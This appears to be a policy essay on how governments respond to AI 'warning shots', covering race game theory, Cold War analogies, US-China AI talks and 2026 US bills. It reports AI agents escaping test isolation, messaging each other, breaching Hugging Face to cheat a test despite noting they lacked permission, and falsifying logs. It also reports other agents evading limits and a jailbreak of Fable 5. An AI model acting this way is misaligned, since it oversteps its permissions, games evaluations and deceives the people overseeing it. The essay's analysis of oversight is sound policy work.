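In a simpler invented game, both states can choose to stop. The winner of the race gains 100. If either state races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by *D*. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and if both stop, each gets zero. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

| | Its rival races | Its rival stops |
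|---|---|---|
| *D* = 300, the state races | −10 | 40 |
| *D* = 300, the state stops | −60 | 0 |
| *D* = 600, the state races | −70 | −20 |
| *D* = 600, the state stops | −120 | 0 |

If the rival races, racing is better by 50 at any value of *D*, because of the same cancellation effect. When *D* is 300, racing is also better if the rival stops. Both states therefore race and get −10 each, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Gilman saw among AI companies. When *D* is 600, a state does better by stopping if its rival stops. The best response to a rival that stops changes at a *D* of 500, where the expected loss from racing alone equals the prize.

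A warning that raises the perceived *D* from 300 to 600 can make mutual restraint stable. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reached a similar conclusion, but objects that it describes states deciding whether to start a race, whereas the United States and China are already in one. But states in a race can still negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes did.

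Stability still requires trust, because a state does better by racing if its rival races. When *D* is 600, a state should stop only if it thinks there is less than about a 29% chance that its rival is secretly racing. When *D* is 1,000, it should stop even if it thinks the chance is as high as 67%. Greater fear therefore makes up for some lack of trust, but inspections that reduce suspicion could do the same without a more frightening disaster.

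Both governments also have to take the warning seriously. If Washington believes *D* is 600 but Beijing still believes it is 300, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington will race too because it knows this.

The game probably makes racing look too attractive in one respect, because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two racers cutting corners raised the chance of disaster to 30%, a state that put *D* at 600 would do slightly better by stopping even while its rival raced, with a payoff of −120 instead of −130.

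### Hiroshima, Sputnik and Cuba

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed what atomic weapons could do. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority would inspect freely, and no great power could veto the punishment of a state that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was working.

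The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, because under the Baruch Plan it would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs. The United States opposed that order because it would have given up its advantage for a promise it could not check. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year. The Soviet Union, which had begun its own project during the war, tested a bomb in August 1949.

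The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It harmed nobody, but Americans realised that Soviet rockets could soon carry nuclear warheads to their cities, and many concluded that they were falling behind. Within a year Congress had created NASA and paid for more science education, and the Defense Department had set up the research agency now called DARPA. The government also sped up its missile programmes. By late 1961 American spy satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

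Sputnik made losing the race look worse without making the race look more dangerous. In the game, this corresponds to raising the prize. If *D* stays at 600 but the prize rises from 100 to 130, racing alone yields 10 instead of −20, and mutual restraint is no longer stable. An AI disaster could have the same effect if it also revealed how powerful the technology was. For example, a government that saw an AI agent black out a rival's cities might want a similar agent for itself.

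In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

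These agreements required much less trust than Baruch's plan. The hotline didn't require either side to give up weapons. Each state could detect most forbidden tests with its own instruments, without sending inspectors. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty left those tests legal. The two sides had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so the crisis helped a proposal that already existed, as with the American safety laws.

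The Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders at the same time, and each could see that the other was frightened. Hiroshima had left the United States with a nuclear monopoly that it was reluctant to give up, while Sputnik frightened the United States about Soviet progress. Three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. The Cuban crisis also sped up part of the arms race, because Soviet leaders had backed down with far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and they built more until they matched the American number around 1970. If AI follows this pattern, rival states are much more likely to agree to exchange warnings after a disaster than to agree to stop the race.

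### If people blame a foreign state

Everyone knew who had put the missiles in Cuba, but the cause of an AI disaster might be unclear, and what people conclude about it could decide whether governments cooperate or race. If the agent in the hypothetical blackout failed on its own, every country that runs similar agents has reason to worry about them, and the two thousand deaths could raise the perceived *D*. If people think a rival state tampered with the agent, they will worry about the rival, and the same deaths could destroy trust.

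In the game, a little suspicion might be enough to make a state race. With *D* at 600, a state should stop if it sees a 20% chance that its rival is secretly racing, but it should race if a suspected attack raises that chance to 40%.

States can react as strongly to a mistaken attribution as to a correct one. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, then under Spanish rule, and more than 250 sailors died. A naval inquiry concluded that a mine had destroyed the ship, newspapers blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. In 1976 a team under Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire in a coal bunker had probably set off the ship's ammunition. The countries were already quarrelling over Cuba, so the explosion wasn't the only cause of the war, but it would have been a poor argument for war if people had thought it was an accident.

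Blaming another country for an accident can also do harm. When Australia called in April 2020 for an independent inquiry into the origin of COVID-19, China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and later on wine. China gave other reasons, but most observers saw the tariffs as retaliation. A government that expects to be blamed has a motive to hide evidence that other countries need to prevent a second accident.

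AI agents make accidents and attacks harder to tell apart. If an American company's agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital would see an intrusion from the United States. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. If such logs misled American officials, they might sincerely offer false evidence of their country's innocence. An attacker could also blame a deliberate operation on a runaway agent.

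In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A quick warning is more useful after an accident than after an attack, because an attacker has no reason to send one, while a warning about an accident gives the other government an explanation before it settles on its own.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

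The United States and China started talking about such warnings before any mid-sized disaster. Their officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. In September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, they held what the Chinese commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They agree on these plans but use different names for the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

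ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article, Gilad Abiri proposed going further and discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

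Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any of the written statements after the talks. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, points out that China's foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

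Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but nobody has a way to check compliance with either.

Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He treated AI misuse as a reason to stay ahead, much as Americans treated Sputnik. Chris McGuire, a former National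 Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave 27 November as the date of the next US-China AI dialogue, but it is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place. The clearest achievement so far is the promise of an incident channel, which, like the 1963 US-Soviet hotline, would require neither side to give anything up.

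A channel between governments is of little use if one side doesn't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. As of 17 November 2026, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

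The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would probably trigger a report. Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn its rival about an incident it hasn't heard of.

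## How governments and voters responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The United States has no federal law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, although several in 2026 gave Congress reason to pass one. The most serious was the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Neither the breach nor the year's other AI incidents did much physical harm, so we can learn more from them about how governments respond to near misses than about what governments would do after a blackout that killed two thousand people.

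### The breach and the other disclosures

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for answers to the test. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was not a prototype, also took part. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they probably had no permission to attack an outside company, but continued anyway. The attack was useless for cheating on the test because most of the agents already had the correct answer. They wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

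OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team closed one of the routes the agents had used, and the company restarted its tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, calling the incident unprecedented (OpenAI, 2026).

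On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

Nobody had to prove that AI was responsible for these incidents, because the developers had the records and admitted it. An engineered pandemic would be most likely to fail this test. But the incidents had no victims for television crews to interview, and they happened during evaluations of hacking ability, which made it easier for people to regard them as a company's laboratory accident.

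### What the companies and the White House did

The companies responded first. OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some training, isolated its test computers more strictly and spent more on monitoring its agents. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in September, after another agent evaded the limits on its internet access. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October.

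Some of these measures address the cause of the breach better than anything Congress has proposed. They also cost OpenAI money, which makes it harder to dismiss them as publicity. However, OpenAI also attributes the new safeguards to the abilities of its next model, Astra, so it might have adopted some of them without the breach. It can also drop them at any time. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour, but at OpenAI's invitation.

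On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it mostly covers measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". This worked fairly well for nuclear companies after Three Mile Island, but they could have lost their plants if it had failed. An AI company that ignores the accord faces no comparable penalty.

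The Senate held a hearing on AI on 30 September. The same day, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI's disclosure in July, so the breach can't have caused it.

### Bills that existed before the breach

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on frontier AI. They had written most of both bills beforehand.

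The first is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Lieu's office, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the breach and to a June dispute over Anthropic's models. But the copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies heard of the breach. Lieu had a proposal ready when a policy window opened, as Kingdon recommends.

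The second is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft they published in early June. Trahan said then that the threats from AI were "here and growing by the day", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Trump administration officials, who had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, then began to take them seriously. If Bullock is right, they changed their minds because of what a model could do, before any of the incidents became public. This fits Matthew Barnett's expectation better than the idea that governments ignore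 AI until it hurts someone.

| Measure | Before the breach became public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu had a full draft | Still in committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | Its sponsors had published an earlier version | Trahan began rewriting it in November |
| State laws on frontier AI | California had one, and legislators in New York and Illinois had passed others | More states may follow in 2027 |
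| FTC investigation | Already under way, according to Axios | The agency confirmed it on 30 September |
| White House accord | The White House had asked Congress for light national rules in March | Six companies signed on 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No bill | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced it in September |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | No caucus | House members launched it in November |

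Lieu's bill also gained supporters slowly after the breach. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists Moran as the bill's only cosponsor until 15 September. Congress was in recess for much of that time, but six members joined on 1 October, shortly after the accord and a month before the elections. By 19 October, twelve of the House's 435 members had cosponsored the bill, two of them Republicans.

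### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the breach?

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. A company would have to be able to stop its system and cut off users. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. After such an incident, the department could order the company to slow or shut down the system. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

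An incident counts if an AI system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An incident that does no damage also counts if the system interferes with an order to shut it down, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal nobody gave it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to qualify easily.

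However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the bill would cover such an incident. The government could argue that it does, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent on another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was a test. The department could revise the definitions of covered companies and systems each year, but the bill doesn't let it revise the definition of an incident.

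The bill less clearly excludes unreleased models. To be covered, a company must offer covered systems to others, as OpenAI does, but the definition of a system does not require each one to be for sale. The revenue test is harder to interpret because it depends on what the company earned from "such technology" in the previous year. If "such technology" means each model separately, even a popular new model would be exempt for its first year because it had no earnings the year before. If it means all of a company's large models together, an unreleased model would probably be covered.

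There is a good reason to exempt tests: researchers deliberately provoke models into lying and hiding things, and a company that had to report every time this worked might run fewer tests. But as written, the exemption may exclude the best-known example of the behaviour the bill is supposed to address. The exemption could instead end when a system reaches computers that its developer doesn't control.

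A legal duty to have an off switch would probably not have prevented the breach. OpenAI could stop its tests at any time, and it began doing so on 19 July. The people who saw the alert on 27 June didn't understand what it meant, so the company didn't stop the tests then. The duty to report would have had the same problem, because the 15-day deadline would run only from when the company knew it had a covered incident. Even counted from the alert, the deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

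The shutdown power also has weak limits. The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident and makes the department report it to Congress, but the order has no expiry date. A company has 48 hours to ask the same department to reconsider, and the order stays in force during the review. If the department doesn't reply within five days, the request is treated as denied. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, but a ruling might come too late to undo a shutdown timed for an election.

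### The FRONTIER Act and the states

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with both problems better. It would require companies to report losing control of a model, even during a test. The bill exempts tests only in a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. It also covers models that a company uses internally. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the breach, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

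The Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or use only if the model posed a present or impending risk of a catastrophe. The bill defines catastrophe almost exactly as SB 53 does. The breach would probably not have met the test for suspension. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the department could renew a final order only if it made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the department would have to justify the order.

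The bill's thresholds are less convincing. Its basic duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the heavier duties, including an annual audit, apply to companies that over three years have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Because a company must meet both conditions, one with billions to spend and no product would avoid these duties. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed outside verifier.

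Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies as computing gets cheaper, but it does not account for progress in algorithms. Even at the slowest rate that Peter Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given ability falls to a ninth in two years. A developer could then match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and would have no obligations under the bill.

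Most of the argument about the bill is over its limits on state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Illinois legislators passed in May. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock called that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its limits on state law made it worse than nothing.

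The federal government had been trying to limit state AI laws for a year before the breach. The Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on such laws by 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader to oppose a Republican's bill that would have made AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and it died in the state senate.

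On 1 July, two weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both events.

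Companies have a reasonable case for one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said at a December event that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on small businesses. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI. A national standard could also be regulatory capture if it mainly removed stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act has substance, since it provides for emergency orders and California's law has nothing like them, but states could no longer correct the Act's mistakes.

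The elections changed this dispute more than the breach did. On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. She had not released the new text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

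### A shutdown in June without a new law

While Congress was discussing drafts, the executive branch had already taken one of the most popular new models off the market. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, after which the model would find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the action to 12 June.

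The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls later in June and that Anthropic then restored access.

The episode resembles the response to terrorism more than the response to industrial accidents. Officials feared that somebody would misuse the technology, they had information that the public lacked, and they acted without waiting for Congress. They also reversed the decision within weeks, much faster than governments give up most emergency powers. But Congress designed export law to keep technology away from foreigners, so it is a poor tool for controlling a model that anyone might misuse. Here it stopped millions of harmless uses by people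 the order did not mention. The episode was therefore a small and brief case of over-restriction, at least for American users.

Lieu's office called this use of export law awkward and offered the Kill Switch Act as a proper replacement. A power designed for the purpose would be easier to target. But the June controls show that a government can shut down a model without such a power, and may do so before any disaster.

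### What voters thought

A September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

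Americans were just as worried about AI before the incidents, so the incidents do not seem to explain these figures. In a poll of 9 to 11 May, 71% thought AI was advancing too fast (YouGov, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran two surveys in 2026, the second of which ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid progress.

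Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI down in July 2023, when the best models could do very little on their own. The organisation behind that poll favours caution, which may have influenced its questions, but the later polls had similar results.

These pollsters asked different questions, so we can't conclude that concern fell from 71% to 64% between May and September, or that the breach had no effect. That would require asking the same question before and after the breach. But the polls do show that the public already favoured restraint before July, when Congress still had not acted.

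The gap between the parties was wider in the September poll than in May, which may be worrying. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September the figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans. Different wording could explain some of this, but Trump had by then spoken out against slowing down, and his supporters may have followed him. If so, the incidents came just as AI safety was turning into a party issue, which the forum author who wrote about epistemological collapse had feared.

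### What the elections were about

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues give majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

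That question combined two subjects, so somebody who fears that AI will escape human control would give the same answer as somebody who objects to a noisy data centre and a higher electricity bill. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that local complaints mattered a good deal. Jobs probably mattered too. In the September poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver in Minnesota told the pollsters' reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving lorries.

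In one fictional scenario, a scandal at the leading maker of AI chips makes the election result still harder to interpret. Five days before the vote, a newspaper reports that American officials believe a woman close to the company's chief executive is a Chinese intelligence asset. He later admits to an affair and resigns, then returns after the president lobbies the board. The scandal raises questions about Chinese access to American chips and the president's friendships, but is unrelated to AI agents escaping from tests.

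Congress also made more progress on these other subjects. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect consumers from the costs of supplying data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. One version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Neither measure would make an American company notice that its own agents had escaped. The chip limits could even speed up the AI race if China responds by putting more money into its own industry.

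Some of the new activity does concern safety. Moran is one of three chairs of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress. Its assessments could help with attribution, but it intends to rely on its members' contacts in industry and government, and it cannot force companies to hand over records.

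At the other extreme, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes, among other criteria, the ability to break into secured computer systems, which the July agents had already done. As with the ten-year halt, whether such a pause would be too restrictive depends on how likely one thinks extinction is.

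### Which of the six outcomes this was

By 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law in response to the incidents. The Associated Press reported that day that members had still not agreed on what a law should include or whether it should override state laws. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January. Any bill that has not passed by then dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

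The federal response so far has therefore been mostly neglect, in the sense that no company has a new legal duty, although there have been hearings, investigations, and many bills. The neglect may be temporary, because only four and a half months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and Congress took longer than that to pass the drug law of 1938 and the Oil Pollution Act.

The new Democratic majorities in Congress make a federal AI law more likely, but Trump can veto it. To override him, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. States may act sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships in January.

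OpenAI's own safeguards came closest to targeted reform, but they apply only to OpenAI, which can drop them whenever it wants. There were only slight signs of the other outcomes. Users of Fable 5 briefly lost a useful product, the limits on state laws could still become regulatory capture, and the pressure for chip controls is part of the race with China. Nobody used the incidents to weaken civil liberties, perhaps because there was no attacker to hunt for.

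The near miss at Three Mile Island led to real reforms because Congress had given the nuclear regulator power over reactors long before the accident. In 2026 no federal agency had similar power over AI companies, so each reform had to wait for a new law or the companies' consent.

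## What can be settled before a disaster

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, dislikes hearing other campaigners say they just have to hope for warning shots. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she calls it callous to hope for what she is trying to prevent. She also thinks it is bad strategy, because an event only works as a warning for people who already know what it would mean.

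Elmore imagines a misaligned AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients to minimise costs and suffering. The public would hear about the deaths one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another a bad software update, and a bereaved family would suspect murder. By the time investigators found the true cause, most people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew that many linguists thought a machine could not learn language the way ChatGPT did. When she saw it hold a conversation, she changed her mind about how soon superhuman AI would come and left her job to campaign.

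Elmore may be asking too much of the public. Americans didn't need a theory of toxicology to understand the elixir deaths of 1937, because chemists identified the poison within days and a bill was already in Congress. A fairly small group can prepare a laboratory and a draft law without first persuading everyone else.

Elmore thinks campaigners should do the same work whether or not a disaster is coming. A reader replied that anyone who expects a policy window should also keep finished proposals in reserve, protect their credibility and get to know officials early. The forum post on preparing for a warning shot similarly argues that if the response to a disaster could go either way, preparation could make a large difference, and that few people are doing any. People who agree on a response beforehand don't yet know which company, party or country will get the blame, so they have less reason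 to bend the rules in their own favour. But the post warns that people waiting for a warning shot may exaggerate weak evidence, or even be tempted to manufacture a warning shot.

### Draft laws

Drafting a law before a disaster mainly guards against neglect, since lawmakers rarely have time to write one before the public loses interest. A ready draft can also keep them from passing a worse law. After British officials rehearsed an influenza outbreak in 2016, they began drafting an emergency pandemic bill. In March 2020 the government adapted that draft into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed six days after ministers introduced it.

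Six days was too little time to examine an act of more than 300 pages. The act let police detain people who might be infectious. When prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under it, they found all 44 were wrong.

People who draft a law early can check it against incidents that have already happened. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for tests may exclude the Hugging Face breach, and drafters can fix the wording before a disaster. But a law drafted early protects against a bad response only if its authors intended to prevent one. Officials who want wider surveillance also keep drafts ready, as Congress found after September 11.

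### Commitments with a trigger

An if-then commitment names a piece of evidence and states what a company or regulator must do if it appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The trigger is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person he has in mind has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and with the model's help would have a chance of success above about 10%. The developer of such a model must ensure that even a determined user can't get this advice from it, and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even store it.

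People who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can both accept this commitment, because it requires very little beyond testing if the model never arrives. It therefore guards against over-restriction as well as neglect. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold back companies racing for large profits, and thought regulators would eventually have to enforce them.

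Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and said it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and California and New York later made developers publish their own.

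In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models developed dangerous capabilities, but the federal government had done little.

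In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent ones. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would be expensive. Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, which Karnofsky led, but came to think that honesty was better than a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it now sets its own safety goals and mostly judges its own progress towards them.

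The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises from any AI company worthless. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the new policy three more times.

Researchers can also find reasons not to act on a trigger once it occurs. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people writing such commitments in 2020 would have wanted a pause if an AI deceived its makers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, yet companies kept developing them. Elmore remembers AI safety researchers agreeing that such a finding would be a reason to stop everything. When an Anthropic experiment produced one, they argued about whether it counted.

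Triggers would probably work better if outsiders could check them quickly. It takes months to establish whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and experts may still disagree. It is much easier to tell whether an agent has reached a computer its developer doesn't control. A law could require the developer to stop running that agent until an outside investigator agrees it is safe to continue.

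### Reports and independent investigators

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, removed the names and circulated the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty if someone promptly reports a mistake they made by accident.

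AI companies similarly need to warn each other, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that neither of the two federal agencies he would put in charge has the power to demand such reports.

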